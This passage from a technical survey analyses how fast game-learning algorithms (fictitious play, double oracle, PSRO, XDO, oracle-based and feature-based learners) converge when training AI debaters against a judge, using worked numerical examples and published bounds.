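In the hidden version of the running example, the judge can assign any win rate to any pair of lines, so these games can occur as debates. The game with k = 30 has 956 moves. If the judge makes each debater's other 44 lines lose to all 956 of the opponent's, the gap in the 1,000-line debate shrinks at a rate of t^(−1/30), and halving it eventually takes about a billion times as many rounds.

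The slow rate sets in only when the gap is already small or after a very large number of rounds. In the 11-move game, the setup move has a payoff of about three million, while a win at rock-paper-scissors earns 1. Scaling payoffs to win rates divides them all by the same factor, so each round after the first can raise the top score by only about a millionth. On a scale from −1 to 1, the gap is below 0.01 after about 200 rounds, and the slow rate applies only to what is left. For larger k, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono calculate that the first outer phase alone takes about 10^67 rounds for k = 4 and 10^1742 for k = 6. They do not claim that such extreme payoffs are necessary, and a better construction might be slow at ordinary precision.

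The theorem therefore shows that fictitious play has no convergence rate of the form O(t^(-c)), with a fixed c > 0, that holds in all zero-sum games, even if the constant factor can depend on the game. But it gives no reason to expect slow convergence when the judge's preferences have not been tuned to dozens of digits.

### Games on which it is fast

The proof for matching games shows why fictitious play is fast in the easy cases. When ties are broken in a fixed order, play alternates between two kinds of phase. Each pair of phases adds at most a constant to the summed regret D and lasts at least on the order of D rounds, so regret grows no faster than √t. This bound doesn't depend on the number of moves.

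*Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) proved the same rate for a generalised rock-paper-scissors. Its n moves form a ring in which each move beats one neighbour, loses to the other and draws with the rest, and the size of a win can vary around the ring. The result holds for any tie-breaking rule, provided both players use the same one and start from the same strategy. Play cycles through the moves in ring order, and regret grows at a regular pace from one cycle to the next.

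In both families of fast games, accumulated regret makes later phases longer, and nothing in the game can shorten them again. In the slow games, certain moves or ties make the phases as short as the early ones again without reducing the regret. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono list a general description of the fast games as an open problem. Nobody has shown whether fictitious play would be fast or slow on a typical debate.

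Changing the algorithm can also help. Ordinary fictitious play gives the new best response a weight of 1/(t + 1) in the average. Markakis and Santorinaios (2026), in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, instead choose the weight that minimizes the new gap. If both players start with rock, the best response is paper, with a best weight of 2/3. The averages become one third rock and two thirds paper, which makes paper and scissors equally good responses. If the players pick paper again, the best weight is zero and the method gets stuck. Their algorithm, Almost Greedy Fictitious Play, avoids this by requiring a small minimum weight.

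Its gap shrinks like 1/(κT) over T rounds, where κ depends on the game and can be very small. In experiments on random games with n moves, the gap was roughly of order n/T. But in a debate with an unknown judge, choosing the weight requires accurate estimates of the gap at many candidate averages, which a few verdicts can't provide.

### Fictitious play on a game tree

With visible arguments, Alice has 10^111 complete plans, too many to list and average over. *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) shows how to get the same result as averaging over plans by using move probabilities at each information set. Its first algorithm, extensive-form fictitious play (XFP), computes a best response by working through the game tree, then mixes it into the average policy.

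Let α be the weight of the new best response, and let x and x′ be the probabilities that Alice's own earlier moves lead to some information set under her average policy and under the best response. At that information set, XFP moves her average policy towards the best response by the fraction

αx′ / ((1 − α)x + αx′).

Suppose Alice's average policy opens on cost 20% of the time and then closes with statistics 40% of the time. The new best response always opens on cost and closes with statistics. With α = 0.1, the best response gets a weight of 0.1/(0.18 + 0.1) = 0.36 in Alice's closing choice after she opens on cost, so the probability of statistics rises from 40% to 61%. Mixing in 10% of the best response at each information set separately would have raised it only to 46%.

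These are the sequence-form averages from the first section. XFP therefore produces the same distribution over debates as fictitious play on complete plans, and Robinson's theorem also applies to it. Each round takes time proportional to the number of positions in the tree instead of the number of plans.

The slow rates also apply to XFP. In 2015, Heinrich and colleagues could still cite Karlin's conjecture as a reason to hope that fictitious play converges as fast as counterfactual regret minimisation. With hidden arguments, XFP is equivalent to fictitious play on a 1,000 × 1,000 table, so the 2026 games show that this speed can't be guaranteed in general. With visible arguments, the exponent in Robinson's bound is smaller than 1/10^1000, and no better general rate is known.

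### Best responses learned from samples

Fictitious self-play (FSP), the second algorithm of Heinrich and colleagues, doesn't need a model of the judge. Each debater plays against the opponent's average policy, stores the results, and uses reinforcement learning to find an approximate best response. It approximates its own average policy by supervised learning on its past behaviour. Neural fictitious self-play, a later version, uses neural networks for both policies.

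The guarantee for FSP comes from a generalisation of fictitious play by David Leslie and Edmund Collins. It allows each response at round t to fall short of the best by up to εₜ, and it allows errors in the averaging. The averages still converge if εₜ goes to zero, the averaging errors cancel out over time, and the weights of new responses shrink to zero slowly enough that their sum is infinite. The guarantee holds only in the limit, so it gives no number of rounds, and it does not cover a learner whose responses always stay five percentage points short of the best.

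Knowledge from one round does carry over to the next, because the opponent's average changes slowly. Heinrich and colleagues prove that a response within ε of the best is still within

ε + α(R − ε)

of the best after the next update, where R is the range of possible payoffs. In debate R is at most 1. With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, the shortfall grows to at most 0.0595, so reinforcement learning has to make up less than one percentage point. When α has fallen to 0.0001, it has to make up less than a hundredth of a point. Heinrich and colleagues took this as a sign that a fixed amount of learning per round might be enough, but they left the question open. Smaller corrections are also harder to detect from noisy verdicts.

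A smoothed version of fictitious play has finite-sample guarantees in games where each player makes one choice. A player chooses each move with probability proportional to exp(estimated payoff/τ), where τ is the temperature, instead of always choosing the move with the highest estimated payoff. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Best-Response Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Matrix Games* (Faizal, Ozdaglar and Wainwright, 2024) studies players who see only their own realised payoffs. Each player updates its payoff estimates and its strategy on different timescales. The players reach an ε-equilibrium after a polynomial number of samples, without separate exploration.

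The temperature τ must be high enough to keep Alice's estimates up to date and low enough to keep her close to a best response. Suppose her cost argument wins 38% of the time against Bob's current strategy and her safety argument wins 62%. At τ = 0.1 she still argues cost in about 8% of debates, which keeps her estimate of it current, but she loses some debates she could have won. At τ = 0.02 she argues cost about once in 160,000 debates, which is almost a best response, but she would hardly notice if Bob stopped rebutting it. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2023) includes the smoothing bias from a positive τ in its bound on the gap.

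That paper and *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2024) extend the approach from one-shot games to Markov (stochastic) games. Earlier methods of this type that learned only from payoffs had guarantees only in the limit. The result for one-shot games covers a hidden debate if each of the 1,000 lines counts as one move, although a bound polynomial in 1,000 can still be very large. None of these results gives a finite-sample bound for FSP on a game tree with hidden information.

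## How many best responses double oracle methods need

In fictitious play, each player responds to the average of everything the opponent has played, so early mistakes affect play for a long time. Double oracle, from McMahan, Gordon and Blum's *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003), also keeps the earlier strategies, each a complete plan for playing the game, but computes the best mix of them.

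1. Each debater starts with one plan.
2. The developer solves the restricted game, in which the debaters may only mix the plans they have so far.
3. For each debater, a best-response oracle finds the best plan in the full game against the opponent's mixture from step 2.
4. These plans join the debaters' sets, and steps 2 and 3 repeat until neither debater can gain from a new plan.

The oracle's answers also give the exploitability gap at each iteration.

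In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both players start with only rock. The best response to rock is paper, so both add it. In the restricted game with rock and paper, both play paper, so they add scissors. The third restricted game is the full game, and its solution is the exact equilibrium. In the same game, fictitious play takes about 18,000 rounds to reach a gap of 0.01.

McMahan and colleagues tested double oracle on a robot that crosses a room while an opponent hides sensors there. The method needed 14 to 47 iterations, though the number of possible paths was very large. On one map with 92 sensor placements, it took 30 iterations and 18 seconds. Solving the whole game as one linear program took almost two and a half hours, partly because the computer ran short of memory.

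Every iteration before the last adds at least one plan, so the number of iterations can't exceed the two players' total number of plans. In *An Exact Double-Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information*, Bošanský, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2014) described estimating how many iterations to expect as an open problem. The worst-case limit is useful for a debate with hidden arguments, where each debater has 1,000 lines and the limit is 2,000 iterations. With visible arguments, Bob alone has 10^1110 plans, so the limit is too large to be useful.

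### When reinforcement learning supplies the responses

Nobody can compute an exact best response in a large game, so policy-space response oracles (PSRO), from *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), use a neural network for each response. While Bob's mixture stays fixed, Alice faces a single-player problem, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can search for her best response. The developer then simulates games between the new policy and every stored opponent, and uses the results as payoffs in the next restricted game.

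*XDO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents a small game that is hard for this method. Suppose Alice opens a debate on either cost or safety, and Bob hears which. Both then make a statement at the same time, and the statements beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors. Alice has six plans, because she picks one of two topics and one of three moves. Bob has nine, because he picks one of three moves for each topic.

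McAleer and colleagues ran PSRO on this game 150 times with exact best responses and random starting plans. It added all six of Alice's plans in every run and all nine of Bob's in 122 runs. Bob needed only three: rock on both topics, paper on both, and scissors on both. Mixing these evenly gives each move a probability of one third on either topic. But PSRO adds whichever plan is best against the current mixture, and it rarely ends up with just those three.

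If Bob has A moves on each of m topics, he has A^m plans. With 20 topics and three moves on each, that is about 3.5 billion plans in a game with only 180 endings. The best known guarantee for PSRO does not rule out adding all of them, so the limit on how many it adds grows exponentially with the number of information sets.

A double oracle method can need many iterations even if it chooses plans perfectly. Suppose each debate starts with one of k questions, drawn at random, and both debaters then simultaneously choose one of n statements. If each question needs its own mixture, Bob must match k(n − 1) independent probabilities. A mixture of m plans has only m − 1 adjustable probabilities, so he needs at least k(n − 1) + 1 plans. With 1,000 questions and ten statements, he needs at least 9,001 plans.

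### Exponential lower bounds

Double oracle can take exponentially many iterations even when a game has an equilibrium with only one or two plans per player, as in the games that Zhang and Sandholm (2024) studied in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*.

One of them is the bigger-number game, which can occur in the running example with hidden arguments. Each debater has lines numbered from 0 to 999. If both choose the same number, each has an even chance of winning. Otherwise the bigger number wins 75% of the time, or always if it is bigger by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both debaters to choose 999. But if no plan so far is above 600, no best response can be above 601, because any higher number would win only 75% of the time and 601 would do better against the highest number in use. The highest number therefore rises by at most one per iteration.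 From two random starting lines, double oracle needs at least 333 iterations on average.

If the debaters spell out their numbers in k yes-or-no statements, there are 2^k possible numbers, and each additional statement doubles the number of iterations. A compact description of this game has a number of states proportional to k, because it only has to track who is ahead. The number of iterations is therefore exponential in the size of the compact description, but not in the size of the game tree, which has 4^k endings.

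Zhang and Sandholm also show that double oracle can need a number of best responses exponential in the size of the game tree, but this result assumes that the choices the algorithm leaves open are made adversarially, meaning in whichever way makes it run longest. These choices are where to start, which equilibrium of the restricted game to use if there are several, and which best response to add if several are equally good.

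| Zero-sum game | Players see the current position? | Is the compact description a tree? | Adversarial choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the opponent's k-bit string | Yes | No | None, but slow only for a very small gap |
| Bigger number | No | No | None, with a random start |
| Bigger number, no bonus for a lead of one | Yes | No | Best responses |
| k questions with two statements each | Yes | Yes | Start, restricted equilibria and best responses |

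In the last game, chance draws one of k questions, both debaters see it, and each says 0 or 1 at the same time. On question 1, Alice wins if the statements match. On every other question, Bob wins only if he says 1 and Alice says 0, so Alice cannot lose if she says 1. A plan is a list of k digits, which we can read as a binary number with question 1 as the leading digit. Alice starts with all ones and Bob with all zeros.

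1. Against Alice's all ones, Bob can win only question 1, by saying 0 there. Half of his 2^k plans do this and are equally good. The adversary adds the next one in numerical order.
2. Alice's best response is to copy the plan that Bob is currently using, which wins every question.
3. In the next restricted game, Bob switches to his new plan. It has a 1 somewhere that each of Alice's copied plans has a 0, so every copy now loses a question. Alice does no better with the copies than with all ones, and the adversary returns her to all ones.

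This continues for at least 2^(k−1) iterations, and until then Alice could raise her win rate by 1/k. With 21 questions, the game has 84 endings, and the gap stays at 0.048 for more than a million iterations.

### Can this happen when Bob hears Alice?

Zhang and Sandholm call this game fully observable because both players know the question, but the players speak simultaneously. The same slow run can happen in a debate where Bob sees Alice's argument before replying. Suppose each of Bob's plans fixes one reply per question, whatever Alice says. When Alice plays all ones, Bob never has to reply to a 0, so these plans remain among his best responses. The restricted games have the same payoffs as before, Alice's best response is still to copy Bob, and the gap stays at 1/k.

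A debate with visible arguments can therefore contain the construction if chance draws the question, as it does in real training. But the run depends on Bob having bad replies to statements that Alice doesn't currently make. If he breaks ties by choosing the best reply at every position, including those that follow such statements, he contradicts Alice on question 1 and answers 1 to any 0 on the others. This plan and Alice's all-ones plan form an equilibrium, so the algorithm stops.

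Training against the current Alice never reaches those unused replies, so reinforcement learning does little to shape them. They may be arbitrary, but they need not be the worst possible ones. Zhang and Sandholm leave open whether double oracle can take exponentially many iterations on a game tree if any of the adversarial assumptions is dropped. The construction also fails if the developer adds only plans that improve a player's payoff, because Bob's new plans never improve his. However, nobody has shown that this rule guarantees a polynomial number of iterations.

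When arguments are visible, a pure equilibrium always exists, and it needs only one plan per debater. The games above show that the search for it can still be long.

### Mixing arguments instead of whole plans

Extensive-form double oracle (XDO), which McAleer and colleagues proposed, builds a larger restricted game from the same plans. At each information set, a debater may use any argument that a stored plan uses there. In the two-topic game, suppose Bob has stored rock-paper, paper-scissors and scissors-rock, where each pair gives his moves on cost and safety. PSRO can mix only these three plans, while XDO lets him use any move on either topic, so all nine plans are available.

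If a best response beats the restricted equilibrium, it must use an argument at some information set that the restricted game doesn't yet allow there. Every iteration before the last therefore adds at least one action at an information set, so the number of iterations can't exceed the total number of such actions. This limit is 84 in the game with 21 questions, where plain double oracle can take more than a million iterations. In the running example, the limit is 2,220 with hidden arguments and 1,111,110 with visible ones.

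These limits are often pessimistic, because one response can add arguments at many information sets. McAleer and colleagues prove that XDO stops after 2n iterations in a game with k identical copies of an n-option matching game, regardless of k. When both methods used oracle best responses in Leduc poker, a small version of poker used for testing, XDO had lower exploitability after 7 iterations than PSRO had after 150.

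The sequence-form double oracle of Bošanský and colleagues also needs a number of iterations at most polynomial in the size of the tree. It adds sequences of a player's moves instead of whole plans. A new sequence may lead to a position where the opponent has no allowed move yet. The algorithm then treats the position as a temporary ending and values it by assuming that the player to move follows a fixed default strategy while the other player responds optimally. On Leduc poker it took more iterations than XDO because it adds fewer moves in each one.

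### How accurately to solve each restricted game

Fewer iterations don't help if each one is very expensive. XDO solves its restricted games with an algorithm such as counterfactual regret minimisation, and halves the permitted gap after each expansion. Halving the gap can quadruple the number of passes. Tang, Dinh and colleagues (2023), in *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games*, show that the total can therefore grow like 4^k, where k is now the number of restricted games. Ten expansions can multiply the work by about a million. Their Periodic Double Oracle instead looks for new best responses after a fixed number of passes, for example every 50. Its cost is of order

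k|A||S|³/ε²,

apart from smaller terms, where |S| is the number of information sets and |A| the number of moves at each. The authors call this sample complexity, but it counts information sets visited by an algorithm that knows the payoffs exactly, not episodes.

The follow-up *Sample-Efficient Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle in Extensive-Form Games* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaces |S| with X, the number of information sets in the final restricted game. Its Adaptive Double Oracle also chooses the number of passes based on the current game's size. By the paper's comparison, double oracle beats counterfactual regret minimisation when kX³ is smaller than |S|³.

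Suppose that a visible debate in which each debater makes three statements needs only two arguments at every turn. Then X is 63, compared with 111,111 information sets in the full game, and k is at most 63. The bound falls by a factor of about 87 million. However, the 2024 formula measures the work of a best response by the size of the restricted game, whereas the 2023 analysis counts it as a pass through the full tree. With an unknown judge, a debater has to try arguments outside the restricted game to find out whether they are better.

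An earlier method, Online Double Oracle, runs Hedge on the plans found so far and starts over with equal weights when a new one arrives. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) reduces the waste from starting over by giving the new plan the weight it would have had if it had been available from the start. This weight depends on the plan's total payoff over the past t rounds, which is t times its payoff against the opponent's average strategy because payoffs are linear. If two old plans have weights 2 and 1 and the new one gets 3, their probabilities become 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, whereas a reset would give each plan 1/3.

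After T rounds, the gap is of order √(k/T) instead of √(k ln k/T), where k is now the larger of the two players' final numbers of plans. For k = 100, removing the logarithm reduces the number of rounds needed for a given gap by a factor of about 4.6. The theorem assumes exact payoffs and a limit on how much weight new plans take from old ones. It also measures the gap only among the plans found so far, so a better plan could still exist.

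In three-card Kuhn poker, Virtual Double Oracle found the plans needed for an equilibrium after about 20 best-response queries, while the version with resets took about 55. The advantage is less reliable when the responses are inaccurate, as they would be for a debater trained on verdicts. When Wang and colleagues replaced 10% of the moves in each response with random ones, the undiscounted method had a larger gap than the version with resets in both of the larger games they plotted. Discounting past payoffs corrected this, but the best discount differed between games.

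### From iterations to episodes

These results count an oracle call as one step, but a debater has to learn each response from verdicts. Suppose Alice trains against a fixed Bob in the running example with hidden arguments. She has 1,000 lines, and in the worst case the single-player lower bound applies to her search, so she needs 10^5 debates at ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms throughout. Bob needs the same number, so one iteration of double oracle can take 2 × 10^5 debates. That is almost as many as the 2.2 × 10^5 that no-regret self-play needs to solve the entire game at the best general rate.

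With visible arguments, the comparison can favour double oracle. If Bob uses a single plan, Alice's statements determine his replies, and she again has only 1,000 possible debates to compare. If Bob mixes m plans, she may have to learn a separate answer to each, which takes up to m times as many debates. The table assumes that the debaters learn every response from scratch. Its last column also assumes that each debater faces a mixture of t plans in iteration t.

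| Method | Hidden arguments | Visible, opponent uses one plan | Visible, opponent mixes all its plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double oracle, 1 iteration | 2 × 10^5 | 2 × 10^5 | 2 × 10^5 |
| Double oracle, 30 iterations | 6 × 10^6 | 6 × 10^6 | 9 × 10^7 |
| Double oracle, 100 iterations | 2 × 10^7 | 2 × 10^7 | 10^9 |
| No-regret self-play, best general rate | 2.2 × 10^5 | 1.1 × 10^8 | 1.1 × 10^8 |

Zhang and Sandholm write that double oracle usually needs only tens or hundreds of iterations in practice, even in very large games. If a visible debate took 30 iterations, double oracle could need anywhere from about 18 times fewer debates than the general rate for self-play to almost as many. The guarantee for XDO is far weaker, with a limit of 1.1 million iterations. If each iteration takes the full 10^8 or so debates needed to learn a response at every information set, that limit amounts to about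 10^14 debates.

Multiplying iterations by debates per response overstates the number of debates needed if the developer keeps old verdicts. The judge's win rate for a transcript doesn't depend on which strategies produced it, so a verdict from iteration 3 is still useful in iteration 30. At worst, the developer tests all million transcripts, which takes about 10^8 debates regardless of the number of iterations. Longer debates have far too many possible transcripts to test them all.

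PSRO also needs payoffs for its restricted games. After 100 iterations, each debater has about 100 policies, which makes 10,000 pairs. Measuring every payoff to within about five percentage points takes 400 debates per pair, or four million in total. XDO doesn't need this payoff table, but it has to solve a restricted game with many more strategies. In McAleer and colleagues' neural version of XDO, solving the restricted games used a large share of the training experience and reduced the method's advantage.

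McAleer and colleagues prove that if neither player can gain more than ε₂ within the restricted game, and each learned response is within ε₁ of the best, then when XDO stops, neither player can gain more than ε₁ + ε₂ in the full game. To keep the two players' possible gains to a total of 0.1, a developer could set both ε₁ and ε₂ to 0.025. Learning a response to within 0.025 of the best takes 16 times as many debates as learning one to within 0.1.

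More accurate responses can also increase the number of iterations. In the bigger-number game, the next number up wins every debate, and any number above that wins 75% of debates. A learner that can distinguish these win rates moves up one number at a time and needs at least 333 iterations on average. A learner that picks at random among all numbers that win at least 75% of debates skips about half of the remaining numbers each time and will probably finish within about ten iterations.

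## Proofs that assume structure in the space of arguments

Suppose each debater makes one statement of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, so there are 10^400 possible statements. Even if neither debater hears the other, the general rate of (XA + YB)/ε² from Bai and colleagues comes to about 2 × 10^402 debates at ε = 0.1, which is too many for the bound to be useful for free text. A better algorithm wouldn't help, because the judge could favour just one of the 10^400 statements without the learner knowing which. A useful bound requires assuming that a verdict on one argument gives information about others, or that the learner has a source of information besides verdicts.

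### Low regret with an oracle

*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) treats a debate as a game in which each player picks one of N actions. If the actions are all messages of n bits, then N = 2^n, and the paper considers n in the hundreds or thousands. The goal is for both regret and computing time per round to grow only with log N. This is impossible without further assumptions, so the paper gives each player an optimisation oracle, a kind of best-response oracle that takes the opponent's past moves and returns the action that would have earned the most in total against those moves.

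A player who always plays what this oracle returns is using fictitious play, which an opponent can predict. Elad Hazan and Tomer Koren proved in 2016 that more sophisticated uses of the oracle still need computing time of order √N to guarantee low regret. For n = 1,000, that is 2^500 steps.

A smooth oracle avoids this by adding a random number to each action's total before picking the highest. This algorithm, follow-the-perturbed-leader, comes from Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala. In a bridge debate of 10,000 rounds, the added numbers average about 120. If the cost argument trails the safety argument by 50 total wins, Alice still picks it 33% of the time, so Bob can't predict her choice. Her expected regret is of order √(T ln N).

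With n = 1,000, ln N is only 693. Ignoring constants, the two players' summed regret corresponds to a gap of 0.1 after about 277,000 rounds. Chen and colleagues' own algorithm achieves the same rate with high probability. It also limits how much a player could have gained by replacing every use of one action with another, a guarantee that matters mainly outside zero-sum games. The algorithm calls the oracle about T · log(T/δ) times per round, or about four million times in this example.

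The logarithm helps much less once Bob hears Alice, because an action is then a complete plan that specifies a reply to each of her 2^n possible messages. There are (2^n)^(2^n) such plans, so the logarithm of their number is again exponential in n. One could count only the plans that a particular neural network can express. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has at most 2^(16 billion) settings. The natural logarithm of that number is about 11 billion, and the same formula then gives about 4 × 10^12 rounds.

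### What the oracle has to know

The number of rounds is small because the hard work happens inside the oracle. Chen and colleagues count each oracle call as one unit of time, but answering a call requires knowing how every message would have done against everything the opponent has said. A debater who sees only verdicts doesn't know this. If the judge favours one secret message, finding it takes on the order of 2^n debates, and that whole search falls within a single oracle call.

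In the running example with hidden arguments, the formula gives about 2,800 rounds at ε = 0.1. As with double oracle, learning every response from scratch makes the total far larger, up to about 5.5 × 10^8 debates, compared with 2.2 × 10^5 for no-regret self-play.

The smooth oracle also needs a separate random number for each possible message, and no language model works this way. Chen and colleagues tested two rough substitutes, separately and together, in debates about 100 reading-comprehension questions. The first showed the debaters a noisy version of the judge's current probabilities. The second had them sample their words at random instead of always choosing the most likely one. GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge, and only the debaters could read the passage. One debater defended the correct answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one, for up to five rounds.

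All three variants increased the share of correct verdicts compared with debates without added randomness. The combined variant did best, with a one-sided p-value of 0.045, but this is weak evidence because it is the best of three comparisons. The debaters' weights never changed, so the experiment did not test whether randomness helps debaters learn an equilibrium.

### A small hidden set of good arguments

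Most strings of words are gibberish, so the number of arguments worth considering is far smaller than N. *The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) assumes that a player has an unknown set R of r good strategies. Against any opponent, a strategy in R earns at least 1, and any other strategy earns at most ρ < 1. Chen and colleagues had studied a similar game, but their guarantee was useful only if the bad strategies earned almost nothing.

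The algorithm builds up a set of candidates, much like double oracle.

1. It starts with one arbitrary strategy and runs a standard learner on the candidates it has so far.
2. For each candidate, it asks for the best response to the opponent's past play, giving more weight to rounds in which the learner was likely to use that candidate.
3. It adds these responses and restarts the learner.

A best response always belongs to R, because anything outside R earns less. The candidate set therefore never contains more than r strategies besides the starting one, however large N is. A second learner runs follow-the-perturbed-leader on all N strategies in case no hidden set exists.

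The resulting bound, of order √(T r³ log r), is on swap regret, the most a player could have gained by applying a fixed rule that replaces each of its strategies with another. With r = 100, bringing average swap regret down to 0.1 takes about 4.6 × 10^8 rounds. Ordinary regret, which is enough for a zero-sum game, reaches the same level in about 69,000 rounds with N = 2^1000, without assuming a hidden set. For debate with this N, the new bound is smaller only if r is at most 7.

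The published proof also appears to have a gap. The algorithm adds candidates only during the first log T rounds, which is about 14 rounds in a run of a million. Suppose Bob plays so that Alice's best argument is about cost in those rounds and about safety afterward. The basic algorithm then never adds the safety argument, and its regret grows in proportion to T. Continuing to add candidates throughout training seems to fix this, but requires many more oracle calls.

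A more basic problem is that two debaters can't both have a hidden set in a zero-sum game, unless the set contains every strategy. By the assumption, a good argument earns more than gibberish whatever the opponent says, so Alice and Bob would both do better in a debate where both make good arguments than in one where both talk gibberish. But in a zero-sum game, one debater can do better only if the other does worse.

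The contradiction can be avoided by weakening the assumption to require only that good arguments do better than bad ones against the same statement by the opponent. Best responses then still belong to R, so that step of the proof still holds. Buzaglo and colleagues suggest, as a possible extension, conditions that depend on the opponent's action.

Even so, R may be large. In the simultaneous bridge debate, rebutting cost is Bob's best reply to one argument and his worst reply to the other, so R must include both rebuttals. If R contains every relevant, grammatical argument, a pretrained model already encodes roughly which arguments belong to it, but R is still far too large to list.

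### Predicting verdicts from features

In linear function approximation, m known numbers, called features, describe each position and move, and the expected payoff is a weighted sum of these features with unknown weights. The features of a debate might include whether Alice cited evidence and whether Bob answered her last objection. With 20 features, the learner has to estimate 20 weights, however many transcripts are possible.

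The Eluder dimension, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy proposed in 2013, extends this idea to other sets of candidate judges. It measures how many times a new transcript can surprise a learner. A transcript is a possible surprise at scale β if two candidates differ by more than β on it, even though the squares of their differences on all earlier transcripts add up to at most β². The Eluder dimension at scale α is the length of the longest sequence in which every transcript is a possible surprise at the same scale β, for some β ≥ α.

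| What the learner knows about a judge of 1,000 lines | Eluder dimension at a small scale |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 |
| Every line wins half the time, except perhaps one secret line | 1,000 |
| The win rate is a weighted sum of 20 known features | About 20, up to a logarithm |

The second row is the game from the tabular lower bound. A judge can be simple to describe and still be hard to learn. Neural networks have the same problem, because a single unit can output zero for all but a narrow range of inputs. The number of separate ranges grows exponentially with the input dimension, and so does the Eluder dimension of the class of such units. The linear theorems therefore don't automatically extend to neural network debaters.

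A related measure, the distributional Eluder dimension, replaces single transcripts with probability distributions over them. *Decentralized Optimistic Hyperpolicy Mirror Descent* (2022) describes it as the length of the longest sequence of independent distributions that a class of functions can distinguish.

### Learning values in visible debates

*The Power of Exploiter* (Jin, Liu and Yu, 2021) gave the first guarantee for general function classes in zero-sum Markov games. In these games, both players see the current position and each other's moves, as in a debate with visible arguments. The learner starts with a set of candidate value functions, each of which predicts the payoff from every position and pair of moves.

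The algorithm trains a main player and an exploiter. The main player follows the equilibrium strategy of an optimistic candidate, one that fits the data and predicts a high payoff. The exploiter looks for the main player's weaknesses, so the data include the positions where the main player is most likely to be wrong. To train the other debater, the algorithm repeats the process with the roles reversed.

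The number of episodes depends on the multi-agent Bellman–Eluder dimension, which measures surprises in the Bellman error. This error is the difference between a candidate's prediction at one position and what the same candidate implies one move later. For linear games, the rate is H²m²/ε², where H is the total number of moves by both players and m is the number of features. With 20 features, three statements per debater and ε = 0.1, that is about 1.4 million debates, compared with 1.1 × 10^8 at the tabular rate. The linear rate doesn't depend on the number of possible statements, so it can apply to debates in free text, but the algorithm is not computationally efficient.

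The theorem also assumes realisability and completeness. Realisability means that the candidates include, at least approximately, the true values under equilibrium play and under best responses to the strategies the candidates produce. Completeness means that looking one move ahead from any candidate gives a function in an auxiliary set.

The value of an opening statement can be nonlinear in its features even when the judge's verdict probabilities are linear in them. Suppose Alice devotes a share u of her statement to cost and the rest to safety. She wins with probability 0.8 − 0.6u if Bob rebuts cost, and 0.2 + 0.6u if he rebuts safety. Bob hears her statement and picks the rebuttal that is better for him, so the value of her opening is the lower of the two probabilities. It rises from 0.2 at u = 0 to 0.5 at u = 0.5, then falls back to 0.2 at u = 1. A learner restricted to linear functions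 of u would therefore misjudge the value of some openings, even if it predicted the final verdicts perfectly.

The learner also needs the right features. *Representation Learning for General-sum Low-rank Markov Games* (2022) points out that earlier linear results assume the features are known. In debate, an important feature might be whether a claim is true, which the learner may be unable to compute. If the features record only style, the learner can't represent a judge who rewards accuracy.

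### A measure based on possible judges

Another approach starts with a set of possible judges and studies how quickly a learner can tell them apart through play. The decision-estimation coefficient, from *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021), measures the tradeoff between a learner's regret and the information it gains from its choices, in the worst case over a set of models (here, the possible judges). *On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2023) extends the coefficient to equilibria and proves upper and lower bounds on sample complexity. The upper bound also depends on the logarithm of the number of models.

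Suppose the developer knows that the real judge is one of 1,000 candidates. If some transcript always splits the remaining candidates in half, about ten transcripts are enough, with a few verdicts on each to allow for noise. If each candidate favours a different secret line, one transcript can rule out only one candidate, and the learner may need to test nearly all 1,000 lines. The natural logarithm of the number of candidates is 6.9 in both cases, so the difference must come from the coefficient that multiplies it. Both calculations assume that the real judge is one of the candidates.

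### Features when debaters can't hear each other

A bilinear game can model how two arguments interact in a one-shot debate. Alice's argument has a feature vector x, Bob's has y, and the expected payoff is xᵀMy for an unknown matrix M. The bridge debate fits this form, with one feature for each topic and the four win rates as the entries of M. If each side's arguments have 20 features, M has 400 entries, no matter how many arguments exist.

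Ito and colleagues extended their logarithmic regret bounds to bilinear games with arbitrarily large action sets, whether or not the learner sees the opponent's action. The constants depend on the game. Their benchmark is the best pure strategy against a worst-case opponent, so the bounds don't limit the exploitability gap when good play requires mixing.

In *Towards Provably Efficient Learning of Imperfect Information Extensive-Form Games*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) took the first step towards linear function approximation for game trees with hidden information. They assume that rewards are linear in the features of the underlying position. A player may not see that position, so their algorithm uses composite features for each information set and move, which are weighted averages of the features of the positions in the set. The expected payoff is linear in these composite features.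 The weights depend on Bob's strategy, so they change while he learns.

For large T, regret is at most of order λ√(mH²T), where λ is a "balance coefficient". No algorithm can guarantee regret below order √(m · min(m, H) · T) on every game. With m = 20, H = 3 and ε = 0.1, the upper bound corresponds to about 18,000λ² debates. In the running example, this bound is below the tabular rate if λ is less than about 3.5 with hidden arguments, or about 78 with visible ones, so whether the theorem helps with a long debate depends on how λ grows with the tree.

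### When the judge's state of mind matters

A judge's verdict may depend on a short summary of the debate, such as which side is ahead and which objections remain unanswered. If we treat this summary as the state of the game, many transcripts lead to the same state, and a learner could apply what it learns from one to the others. The debaters can't see this state directly, so the natural model is a partially observable Markov game, in which hidden states produce random observations.

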